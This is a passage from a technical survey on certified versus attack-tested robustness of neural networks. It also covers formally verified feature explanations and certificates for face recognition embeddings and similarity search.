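| Upper limit on robust accuracy | 75.28% | 36.83% |

Unfinished proofs account for at most 1.34 points of the gap. The other 38.45 points are the difference between the upper limits on the two networks' robust accuracy. For the networks to be equally robust, AutoAttack would have to miss counterexamples on more than 38% of the test images for the leading network. Scionis and colleagues found that other strong attacks barely changed the ℓ∞ figures, which makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because most of those attacks also use gradients. The certified network is probably much less robust.

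Most of the difference comes from errors on unaltered images. A network must classify an image correctly before it can do so robustly, and the certified network misclassifies about 43% of unaltered images. Certified training caused much of this loss. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on a single network design, described earlier, MTL-IBP was 24.4 points less accurate on unaltered images at 8/255 than adversarial training was. The gap in accuracy on unaltered images here is 36.4 points, which suggests that other factors contribute too, such as depth. The leading network has 94 layers, while the certified one has seven.

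Loose proofs are still partly responsible for the gap between empirical and certified accuracy, because certified training gives up accuracy to tighten the bounds. Researchers can instead keep the more accurate network, but then the proofs fail, as they did for the adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues tested. In that case, loose proofs may account for almost all of the gap.

Robustness to attacks also comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images, though the loss is smaller. Across the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel found that this accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. Even the leading model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

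### Stability and correctness

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image is locally robust everywhere, at any radius, and a verifier can prove it instantly. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so this classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. Some published results fall below this baseline, including the roughly 9% that Sun and colleagues reached at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.75.

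Whether a model is robust is also separate from whether its robustness can be proved, as Brau and colleagues emphasise. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. If the classifier's margin is 1 and it adds up 784 pixels with weights of +1 or −1, its robust radius in ℓ∞ distance is 1/784, or about 0.0013. That is less than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so the exact certificate covers no change that an ordinary image file could store. Conversely, a network may resist every attack even though there is no practical way to prove that it is robust.

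A wrong decision can also be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, because researchers know the right answers for their test images, but a user in the field does not have those answers. Suppose a system certifies 700 of 1,000 decisions and 600 of those 700 are correct. Its certified accuracy is 60%, but a certified decision has an 86% chance of being correct. Another model could have the same certified accuracy but a much lower chance that a certified decision is correct. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model runs, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close.

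Robustness is undesirable near a real boundary between classes. For example, if inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1, with negative numbers in class A and positive numbers in class B, a classifier that goes by the sign is always right. But its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 is only 90%, because the 10% of inputs within 0.1 of zero are also within 0.1 of the other class. No classifier can do better, since the inputs it classifies robustly as A must lie at least 0.2 away from those it classifies robustly as B. A certificate of radius 0.1 at the input 0.05 would prove an error, because the classifier would have to give 0.05 and −0.04 the same class, though they belong to different ones.

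Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this argument to images. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when classes overlap, as when a picture looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Requiring one answer throughout a neighbourhood mixes each image's class with those of its neighbours, which increases the overlap. They estimate that this limits any classifier to a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10.

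The estimate is hard to reconcile with the attack results. Zhang and Sun compare this ceiling with a best achieved figure of 62.84%, which certified training approaches only at radii well below 8/255, and the ceiling falls as the radius grows. Yet the top RobustBench model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Either AutoAttack misses counterexamples on nearly 8% or more of the images, or the ceiling is too low. The principle that some inputs should not be robust holds either way, but how much it limits robust accuracy on real photographs is uncertain.

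### Where tests do better

A certificate covers only the perturbation set in its statement, and verifiers handle few kinds of set well. An attacker or tester can use any change that a program can apply or a camera can record. The 2026 competition included a benchmark on robots' indoor vision in which the camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by as little as 0.00025 degrees. A tester can move the camera ten centimetres and test the model on the resulting picture.

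Tests can also switch easily between distances, which exposes robustness that is specific to one of them. Among 20 CIFAR-10 models, Scionis and colleagues ranked one first for ℓ∞ distance, with 66.7% accuracy on attacked test images at a radius of 8/255. They then attacked the same model under ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes and so allows large changes to a few values. Its accuracy was 7.8% at the standard ℓ₁ radius of 12.

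Whole systems are also hard to verify, so verification benchmarks often replace part of a real system with something simpler. One competition benchmark is based on a database index in which the output of one network determines which network runs next. Tools could not easily handle that switch, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. Another benchmark replaces the main component of YOLOv2, a program that locates objects in images, with a much smaller network. The resulting proofs apply to the simplified versions. A test can run the whole original system, including the code around the networks, so any failure it finds occurs in the system that people use.

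Tests are also easier to run on large models. AutoAttack only has to run the model and calculate gradients, and each of these operations takes roughly as long as a training step. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes AutoAttack results at a radius of 4/255 for Swin-B, a vision transformer with 87.8 million weights. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were more than a thousand times smaller, and α,β-CROWN left over a third of their tasks unsolved at a smaller radius. Randomized smoothing can certify models of Swin-B's size, but the certificate applies only to the smoothed version of the model.

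## Explanation as a property that can be proved

Certificates and attack tests both address whether a decision would stay the same if the input changed. People affected by a decision, and auditors of the system, often want to know why the network made it. Answering the first question may not help answer the second. A verifier might prove that a network returns "wolf" for every image within some distance of a photograph, and the proof would be equally valid whether the network responded to the animal or to the snow behind it.

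Explanations in this literature usually identify the input features, such as pixels, that mattered to a single decision. Most methods only estimate which features mattered. A smaller body of work defines an explanation precisely enough that a verifier can prove that a given explanation meets the definition.

### Heuristic explanations and how they fail

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, gives each feature a score. It averages the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. For the toy network's margin at (1, 0) with the baseline (0, 0), x₁ changes by 1 but has a slope of 0, while x₂ has a slope of 2 but doesn't change, so both score 0. Yet lowering x₂ by 0.5 changes the decision. With the baseline (0, −2), the scores are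 −2/3 for x₁ and 8/3 for x₂, so the explanation depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

LIME (2016) runs the network on random variations of the input, fits a weighted sum to the results, and reports the weights as scores. Anchors (2018) looks for a small set of features that, when held fixed, preserves the decision on a high share of random variations, such as 95%.

Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, points out that scoring methods such as integrated gradients and LIME guarantee nothing about how a feature's score relates to its actual importance. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the explanations from some popular scoring methods hardly changed, so those explanations could not have depended much on what the network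 had learned.

An attacker can also change an explanation without changing the decision, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated on image classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). The toy network has the same weakness. At (0.1, 0.05) its margin has a slope of 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so an explanation based on slopes would treat x₁ as irrelevant. At (0.05, 0.1) both slopes are 1, so it would treat the features as equally important. The two inputs are 0.05 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and the network returns A for every input within 0.5 of either.

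A verifier can test whether the feature sets chosen by Anchors guarantee a model's decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on 100 images from each of three collections. The sets guaranteed the decision for 25% of MNIST digits, 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% of images from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs. The rates for SIS, a similar sampling method, were 22%, 0% and 6%. The test is stricter than the claim made for Anchors, which covers only random variations.

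### Sufficient explanations

A set S of features is a sufficient explanation of the decision at x, for a radius ε, if the following holds:

for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, the network returns the same class for x′ as for x

This is local robustness with some features held fixed, so any verifier can check it. The verifier gives each feature in S an interval of zero width and every other feature its usual interval. Many authors call such a set an abductive explanation, a term from logic.

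The original definition let the features outside S take any value, which makes proofs very hard. Durand notes that an early method of this kind handled networks with at most 20 neurons in one hidden layer. Newer work therefore limits changes to those features to a radius ε, which makes the proofs easier and the explanations weaker. A feature outside S is irrelevant only for changes of up to ε, and larger changes to it may matter a great deal.

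The set of all features is always sufficient, because nothing is left to vary. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The informative sets are therefore the minimal ones, where removing any feature loses the guarantee.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient explanation is to free features one at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in x.
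2. Choose a feature and let it vary by up to ε, along with all the features already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether the decision can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

One pass is enough because if freeing a feature allowed the decision to change early on, freeing it later, when even more features can vary, would also allow the decision to change.

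For the toy network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, the algorithm first frees x₁, which can range from 0.4 to 1.6 while x₂ stays at 0. Then s and t both equal x₁, and the margin is 1 + x₁ − x₁ = 1, so x₁ stays free. Next the algorithm frees x₂ as well, but the margin is −0.2 at (1, −0.6), the counterexample found earlier, so it fixes x₂ again. The explanation is {x₂}. Trying x₂ first gives the same result, because the counterexample changes only x₂, so fixing x₁ alone is not enough.

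This calculation used linear bounds. With interval bounds, the algorithm would treat s and t as unrelated when it frees x₁, and would get a lower bound of 1 + 0.4 − 1.6 = −0.2. It would then keep x₁ fixed and return {x₁, x₂}, which is sufficient but not minimal. The guarantee still holds with a weaker verifier, but the explanation can be larger. Durand measured this effect on 100 handwritten digits with a simple network and ε = 0.05. A complete verifier left 165 of the 784 pixels fixed on average, and one based on linear bounds left 322.

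The order in which the algorithm tries features also matters, because a decision can have several minimal explanations. Suppose three features all equal 0, each can change by up to 1, and the margin is

m = 1 + 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃

If only x₁ varies, the margin is at least 0.2, so {x₂, x₃} is sufficient. If x₂ and x₃ both vary, the margin is also at least 0.2, so {x₁} is sufficient. Both sets are minimal, since freeing x₁ together with either of the others can lower the margin to −0.2. The algorithm returns {x₂, x₃} if it tries x₁ first and {x₁} if it tries x₁ last. According to Durand, the number of minimal explanations grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

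To keep explanations small, the algorithm should free the least important features first, using heuristic scores to guess which these are. A wrong guess does not invalidate the guarantee, because the verifier checks every step. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compared several orders on a traffic sign network. Ordering pixels by how much the class score drops when a pixel is blacked out left an average of 737 pixels fixed. Ordering them by a provable bound on the margin when only that pixel varies left an average of 352.

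### When the whole neighbourhood is robust

At ε = 0.4 the toy network's decision at (1, 0) is robust throughout the neighbourhood. The deletion algorithm therefore frees both features, and the explanation is the empty set. This is correct, since no feature has to stay fixed, but it doesn't show what the network responded to. The more robust a network is to changes of size ε, the more often this kind of explanation is empty.

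Networks not trained for robustness have the opposite problem. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255, Durand's verifier could prove at most 40 of the 1,024 pixels irrelevant on average, so the explanation included nearly the whole image. For a network with certified training, the figure rose to 297.

Durand proposes a training method that aims between these extremes, Feature Subset Certified Training. After a few passes through the data, it ranks the pixels of each training image by the size of the network's slope with respect to them. It then holds the highest-ranked pixels constant and applies certified training only to changes in the others. As a result, the network should be provably insensitive to the pixels that matter least, while remaining free to depend on the rest. Durand also reports the size of each network's explanations and the share of images whose explanation is neither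 empty nor the whole image. To show that an explanation cannot be empty, Durand runs AutoAttack on the image and requires the attack to succeed.

Durand describes the results as preliminary, but they suggest a better balance between the two numbers than other robust training methods achieve. The measure conflicts with robustness, because a network can count as explainable on an image only if an attack changes its decision on that image.

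Another response is to choose a larger radius. De Palma and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 to explain the decisions of MNIST networks trained to be robust at 0.2. For the toy network, every radius of 0.5 or more gives the explanation {x₂}. With x₂ fixed at 0, the margin is 1 for any value of x₁.

### Sufficient sets and sets that flip the decision

One can also ask which features could change a decision, rather than which ones keep it the same. A flip set, also known as a contrastive explanation, is a set of features for which some change to those features alone, each by at most ε, changes the decision.

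Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every flip set. Otherwise the decision could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every flip set must be sufficient, because the features outside it contain no flip set. The same argument works with the roles exchanged, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that include a feature from every minimal flip set, and vice versa.

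In the example with three features, the minimal flip sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The minimal sets that share a feature with both are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets found above.

Because of this duality, if a verifier returns a counterexample that changes only x₁ and x₂, every sufficient explanation must contain x₁ or x₂. The duality also implies that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set. A feature that belongs to neither kind of set does not influence the decision within ε.

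### VeriX and FAME

VeriX (Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the deletion algorithm to image classifiers with a complete verifier. It calls the verifier once for every pixel, and each call can take exponential time. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, ran VeriX on small networks. It took an average of 700 seconds to explain a handwritten digit and 1,536 seconds to explain a traffic sign. The explanations contained 472 pixels for the digits, or 60% of the image, and 765 pixels for the traffic signs.

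Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free half of the remaining pixels at once and splits the group again if the proof fails. This takes fewer calls when large groups are irrelevant, but the calls must still run one after another. In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ can each vary alone without changing the decision, but varying both can flip it, so checking them in parallel and then freeing both would be a mistake.

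FAME, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), uses linear bounds to free many features together safely. In the example, the margin starts at 1, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ can lower it by at most 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Any group whose maximum reductions add up to less than 1 can vary together without changing the prediction. FAME therefore starts with the features that can lower the margin least, frees x₂ and x₃ for a total of 0.8, and stops. With several rival classes, it applies a separate limit for each.

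For a real network, the costs come from approximate bounds, which become looser as more features vary. FAME therefore computes them assuming that only a limited number of features change at once. After freeing a group of features, it recalculates the bounds and looks for more to free. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time, still with linear bounds. The resulting explanation is always sufficient, though an exact verifier might be able to shrink it.

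Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, using an ordinary laptop processor. The table gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time per image, over the images that were not fully robust.

| Network | ε | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s |
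| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on every network and gave smaller explanations on three of the four. Its explanations could be smaller despite its weaker verifier because a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest one. The networks are tiny by current standards. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 units, and the one for traffic signs classifies only 86% of its images correctly.

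### Smaller networks and reused work

Bassan and colleagues speed up each call to the verifier by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and add an error range wide enough to cover the difference, so the small network's output ranges always contain the original network's outputs. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original, but the added error may prevent the verifier from proving that a sufficient set is sufficient. When a proof fails, their program runs the suspected counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the program splits some merged neurons and tries again.

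This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it fell from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, which is still almost three hours. The method converges to the same explanation as plain deletion, so the final result is no smaller, but it gives a smaller explanation when the run is stopped early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanation had shrunk to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for plain deletion.

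FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues, reuses work from one call to the next, since consecutive calls differ by only one or a few features. It saves the cases into which branch and bound divided the previous problem and starts the next problem from them. It also saves the input that came closest to changing the decision, and in the next call it first looks for a counterexample by changing only the newly freed feature of that input. Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins by freeing groups of features. Once it has divided a group down to one feature and the proof still fails, it tests all the remaining features one at a time. On a traffic sign network with 20 ReLUs, it took 26 seconds to find the same explanations that a search by groups found in 345.

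For large networks, the limiting factor is the verifier's time limit. Under the standard definition, a pixel stays fixed whether the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 230,000 ReLUs, each explanation took seven hours and contained 731 pixels. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them, so the user cannot tell which pixels matter and which were kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

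De Palma and colleagues therefore record the undecided pixels separately and let them vary while the program tests the rest. This enlarges the perturbation set, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, the explanation then had 733 pixels, and the verifier found a counterexample for 467 of them. The whole set is still a proved sufficient explanation. But the counterexamples don't prove that any of the 467 pixels has to change for the decision to change, because the verifier could neither prove nor refute robustness when only the irrelevant and undecided pixels varied.

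| FaVeX network | ReLUs | Data and ε | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| Fully connected | 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 255, including 94 undecided | 10 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 457, including 249 undecided | 74 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733, including 266 undecided | 109 min |

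The seven-layer networks are by far the largest in these comparisons. Their results are averages over only three images, and their explanations cover more than half of each image.

### Explaining a decision against one alternative

A car that misreads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit is in more danger than one that misreads it as "no passing". Wang and colleagues designed ViTaX for cases like this, where some mistakes matter much more than others. The user names a target class, such as the speed limit, and ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels from the top of this ranking that can all change by up to ε while the target's score stays below the predicted class's.

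The pixels that ViTaX reports are therefore the ones that may vary, whereas those in a sufficient explanation must stay fixed. Its guarantee has the form "even if these pixels change, the stop sign will not become a speed limit". ViTaX reported 121 pixels for an average MNIST digit in 12 seconds, and 31 pixels for a traffic sign in 47 seconds. Wang and colleagues treat these sets as better than the 472 and 765 pixels from VeriX because they are smaller. The comparison is misleading, because ViTaX counts pixels that may vary and VeriX counts pixels that must stay fixed. To turn the ViTaX guarantee for a digit into a sufficient explanation, one would have to fix the other 663 pixels. A small ViTaX set means that the proof failed after only a few sensitive pixels had been allowed to vary.

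One of their own tests supports this. They kept the reported pixels fixed and replaced the others with pixels from images of a target class. The network predicted a class other than the target in 97% of trials on digits but only 70% on traffic signs. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the replacements were not limited to ε, but the reported pixels clearly do not determine the decision on their own.

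The guarantee also covers only the chosen target class. ViTaX did not check the other classes in the experiments, so a change to the reported pixels could still make the network classify the stop sign as "no passing". For larger networks, with up to 694,000 weights, Wang and colleagues used a solver from a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. The solver's guarantees are presumably statistical, like those of randomized smoothing.

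### Certificates that an explanation stays the same

A certificate for a decision does not cover the explanation of that decision, as the toy network's slopes showed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) adapts randomized smoothing to certify the explanation itself. The method calculates a map of pixel importance for many noisy copies of an image, keeps only the highest-scoring pixels in each map, and averages the results. The paper proves a lower bound on how many of the averaged map's top-ranked pixels must remain top-ranked after any change to the image within a given ℓ₂ distance.

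According to Wang and colleagues, Wicker and colleagues later certified that gradient-based explanations stay stable when either the input or the network's weights change slightly.

The toy network shows how bounds can provide such a proof. The slopes of its margin depend only on which ReLUs are active. At (1, 0), s and t are both at least 1 − 2ε within ℓ∞ distance ε, so for every ε below 0.5 both ReLUs stay active and the slopes remain 0 and 2. At (0.1, 0.05), t is 0.05 and can reach 0 at a distance of 0.025, where the slopes change. The decision there is robust up to a distance of 0.55, which is 22 times the distance at which its explanation can change.

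Stability alone doesn't make an explanation correct. A method that highlights the centre of every image would qualify for any stability certificate without examining the network.

### What a user or an auditor can conclude

A certificate helps someone who is worried about input errors. If a sensor is accurate to within 0.01 and the decision has a certified radius of 0.02, sensor error did not change the decision. A flip set helps someone who wants a different outcome, because it lists features whose change could produce one. A sufficient explanation lists features that were enough to guarantee the outcome despite any small changes to the other features.

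Because a decision may have several sufficient explanations, an organisation can hide a feature's influence by publishing one that omits it. Suppose that the margin in the three-feature example decides a loan and x₁ is the applicant's age. The lender can free x₁ first, obtain {x₂, x₃}, and publish that as a proved explanation. The proof is valid, but changing age and x₂ together would reverse the decision. An auditor should instead ask whether age belongs to any minimal flip set. One sufficient explanation without age is not enough to determine this, and checking every combination of features is usually impractical.

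None of these proofs can establish that the features a model uses are relevant to its task. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in a training set has the photographer's name in one corner, and that the network has learned to classify by the name. The decision "horse" may still have a large certified radius, and an auditor who sees only the certificate cannot discover the problem. A sufficient explanation might consist of the pixels that spell the name, with a proof that they guarantee the decision. An auditor who looks at those pixels will recognize that they are irrelevant, but from knowledge of horses rather than from the proof.

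## Face identification: certifying a decision made by comparison

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes. A face recognition system instead compares a photograph with stored ones, usually of people who were not in its training data. It is also an obvious target, because someone who fools it may gain access to a bank account or get past a watchlist.

### Embeddings, angles and thresholds

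A face recognition network turns an image of a face into an embedding, a vector of typically 512 numbers. The network is trained so that embeddings point in similar directions if they come from the same person and in different directions otherwise. The system then measures the angle θ between two embeddings and reports a match if θ is below a threshold τ. Many systems use the cosine of θ instead, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. A threshold of 70° corresponds to a cosine of 0.34.

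Operators choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, note that high-stakes deployments set strict thresholds to reduce false matches, which often means rejecting more legitimate users. The US standards agency NIST reports results for one-to-one comparison at a false match rate of one in a million.

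Verification is one-to-one comparison that checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares its user with the owner. Identification is one-to-many comparison that searches a gallery of enrolled people for a match. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to pass as someone else, which requires bringing the angle between their face embedding and that person's below the match threshold. In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to avoid matching their own stored photograph, which requires pushing the angle above the threshold.

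### Why a search is more exposed

Each entry in a gallery is another chance for a false match. If the false match rate is f and the gallery has N people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in the gallery | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

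The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. But the expected number of false matches is N × f whether or not they are independent, so a stranger searched against a million people at the stricter rate matches one of them on average. Reducing the chance of any false match to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to fool the system. An attacker who will accept a match with any identity in the gallery has a further advantage, because the closest of a million strangers is likely to be near the threshold already, so a small change to the image may be enough to cross it.

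### Why class-score certificates do not carry over

Developers usually train face recognition networks as classifiers. The last layer holds one vector for each person in the training data, and the loss pushes each photograph's embedding towards the vector for the person shown. After training, the developer discards that layer. A certificate based on its scores would prove that a photograph stays closest to a particular person in the training data, which does not help decide whether two photographs of somebody outside that data match. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main obstacle, since a deployed system has neither predetermined classes nor scores for them.

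The property still has the usual form. The precondition is that the image lies within ε of the original, and the postcondition is that the angle between its embedding and the stored embedding stays on the same side of τ. The proof has to change because it must now bound an angle instead of a margin between class scores.

### A certificate for an angle

Suppose that the embedding network F has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ₂ distance. If an attacker changes the image x by δ, where δ has size at most ε, then

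‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ ε

The new embedding therefore lies in a ball of radius ε around the old one. Both embeddings are arrows from the origin, and ‖F(x)‖ is the length of the old one. If ε is less than this length, the arrow turns furthest when it just touches the surface of the ball. At that point it is perpendicular to the radius of the ball, so the origin, the centre of the ball and the point of contact form a right-angled triangle. The side opposite the angle at the origin has length ε, and the longest side has length ‖F(x)‖. Hence

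largest turn = arcsin(ε / ‖F(x)‖)

The stored embedding does not move, so turning F(x) by some angle changes θ by at most that angle. The decision holds as long as the largest turn is smaller than |τ − θ|, the gap between the angle and the threshold. Solving for ε gives

certified radius = ‖F(x)‖ · sin|τ − θ|

For gaps above 90°, the sine falls as the gap grows, so the formula is still valid but too conservative. The table applies the formula to an embedding of length 2 and a threshold of 70°.

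| Decision | Angle to the stored embedding | Turn that would change the decision | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a genuine face | 40° | 30° | 1.00 |
| Rejection of an impostor | 85° | 15° | 0.52 |
| Rejection of a stranger whose closest match in a large gallery is at 72° | 72° | 2° | 0.07 |

Changing the threshold increases the radius for one kind of decision and reduces it for the other. At a threshold of 60°, the radius for the impostor would rise from 0.52 to 0.85, and the radius for the genuine face would fall from 1.00 to 0.68.

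A search that returns only the closest person can also return the wrong person. Suppose the two closest people are at 40° and 60°. If the new embedding turns by 10° away from the first and towards the second, both angles become 50°. Any smaller turn leaves the first person closest, so the certified radius is 2 × sin 10° = 0.35. If the system instead returned everyone below the threshold, an evader would still have to turn the embedding by 30° to avoid matching their own entry.

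The limit of 10° assumes the worst arrangement, in which the new embedding lies directly between the two stored ones and they are 100° apart. The system has both stored embeddings, so it can calculate their actual arrangement. If a and b are the two, scaled to length 1, the distance from F(x) to the nearest point that is equally close to both is

‖F(x)‖ · (cos θ₁ − cos θ₂) / ‖a − b‖

When a and b are 100° apart this gives 0.35 again, and when they are at right angles it gives 0.38.

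These radii are small for a face image. An image of 112 × 112 pixels with three colours has 37,632 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.35 spread evenly alters each by 0.35/√37,632 = 0.0018, which is 0.46 of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Rounding the values to whole steps, as an ordinary image file does, makes a change of size about 0.22. Changing every value by 8/255, the standard ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, makes a change of size 6.1. This is more than three times the length of the embedding in the example, and the formula cannot give a certified radius larger than that length.

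### Why ordinary face training gives tiny radii

Paik and colleagues present their theorem as the first certificate for open-set face recognition, in which the system must handle people it never saw in training. Their main findings, which agree with the derivation above, are that a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ₂ distance is sufficient and that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding. They also derive an upper limit on the achievable radius.

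The difficulty is the length of the embeddings. When Paik and colleagues applied a standard face training method, the certified radii were very small. *ArcFace: Additive Angular Margin Loss for Deep Face Recognition* describes one of the most widely used methods, which rescales every embedding to the same fixed length before computing the loss, so the loss depends only on angles. This makes small radii likely, because a network that made all its embeddings 100 times shorter would have the same loss and accuracy, but its certified radii would be 100 times smaller.

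Training on angles can favour short embeddings. Two embeddings of length 2 at right angles are 2.8 apart, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce them only from images that are at least 2.8 apart. With embeddings of length 0.1, the images need only be 0.14 apart. Such a network can therefore separate people who look alike more easily by shortening their embeddings, but this also lets an attacker rotate an embedding with a tiny change to the image. Brau and colleagues describe a similar effect in classifiers trained without regard to their margin.

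Paik and colleagues therefore proposed a different training method, which produces larger radii, and released a proof-of-concept network. The network has 22 layers and was trained on MS1MV3, a large face photograph collection. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested it on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs on which ordinary face networks make very few mistakes. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the certified network accepted 83.97% of the genuine pairs. At this rate, a stranger would have a 63% chance of matching someone in a gallery of 1,000 people, so a search would need a stricter threshold, which would reject more genuine pairs.

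Four networks trained to resist attacks did much worse in the same test, accepting 12.84% to 51.90% of genuine pairs. They were trained on a different dataset, CASIA-WebFace, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of certification.

The idea also works for comparing images other than faces. *LipSim* (2023) trains a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The network's judgements about which of two pictures is more like a third can then be certified.

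### Smoothing an embedding

Randomized smoothing requires no limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a fixed gallery, a face system is a function that returns one of the enrolled people or "no match", so an operator could smooth the whole system and use the formula of Cohen and colleagues unchanged. This also works for unseen people, because the vote uses only the system's answers, not its class scores. However, the network must recognise faces in very noisy images.

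*RetrievalGuard* (2022) averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and certifies the nearest neighbour in an image search. The proof has two steps. Suppose every embedding has length at most R. Moving the input by r shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, and the overlap limits how far the average can move:

movement of the average ≤ 2R · (2Φ(r/2σ) − 1)

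Here σ and Φ have the same meanings as in ordinary smoothing. Next, let d be the distance to the closest image with a wrong label minus the distance to the closest with the right one. If the average moves by some amount, each distance changes by at most that amount, so d falls by at most twice as much. The search result is safe while d stays positive, which gives

certified radius = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + d/(8R))

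Suppose R = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the averaged embedding is 0.68 from the right person and 1.00 from the closest other person. These are the distances between unit vectors 40° and 60° apart. Then d = 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32, and the radius is 0.10. Since d cannot exceed 2R, no image can get a radius above 1.35σ, or 0.67 here, however many noisy copies the program uses. As in ordinary smoothing, the result holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

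The proof still holds when embeddings are rescaled to a fixed length, because it needs only an upper limit on their length. But it must also hold for the worst network within this limit, so the radius is small even when the right person is clearly the closest.

Speaker recognition is similar to face identification because it also compares the embedding of a new recording with stored ones. Researchers have certified its decisions by averaging embeddings over noisy copies of the audio. Their program calculates a confidence interval for the distance to each enrolled speaker, then uses the intervals of the two closest speakers to compute a lower bound on the certified radius. They tested the method on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices.

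### Certifying changes of pose, age and glasses

Certificates for ℓ₂ distance cover changes that nobody would notice, but real photographs of one person differ in much larger ways. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, studied five of these: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates a realistic face from a list of 512 numbers, and changed the list along five directions, each mainly altering one attribute. After looking at many generated faces, they chose a budget for each direction within which the face still seemed to belong to the same person. To define the perturbation set, they divided each of the five changes by its budget and required the squares of the results to add up to at most 1.

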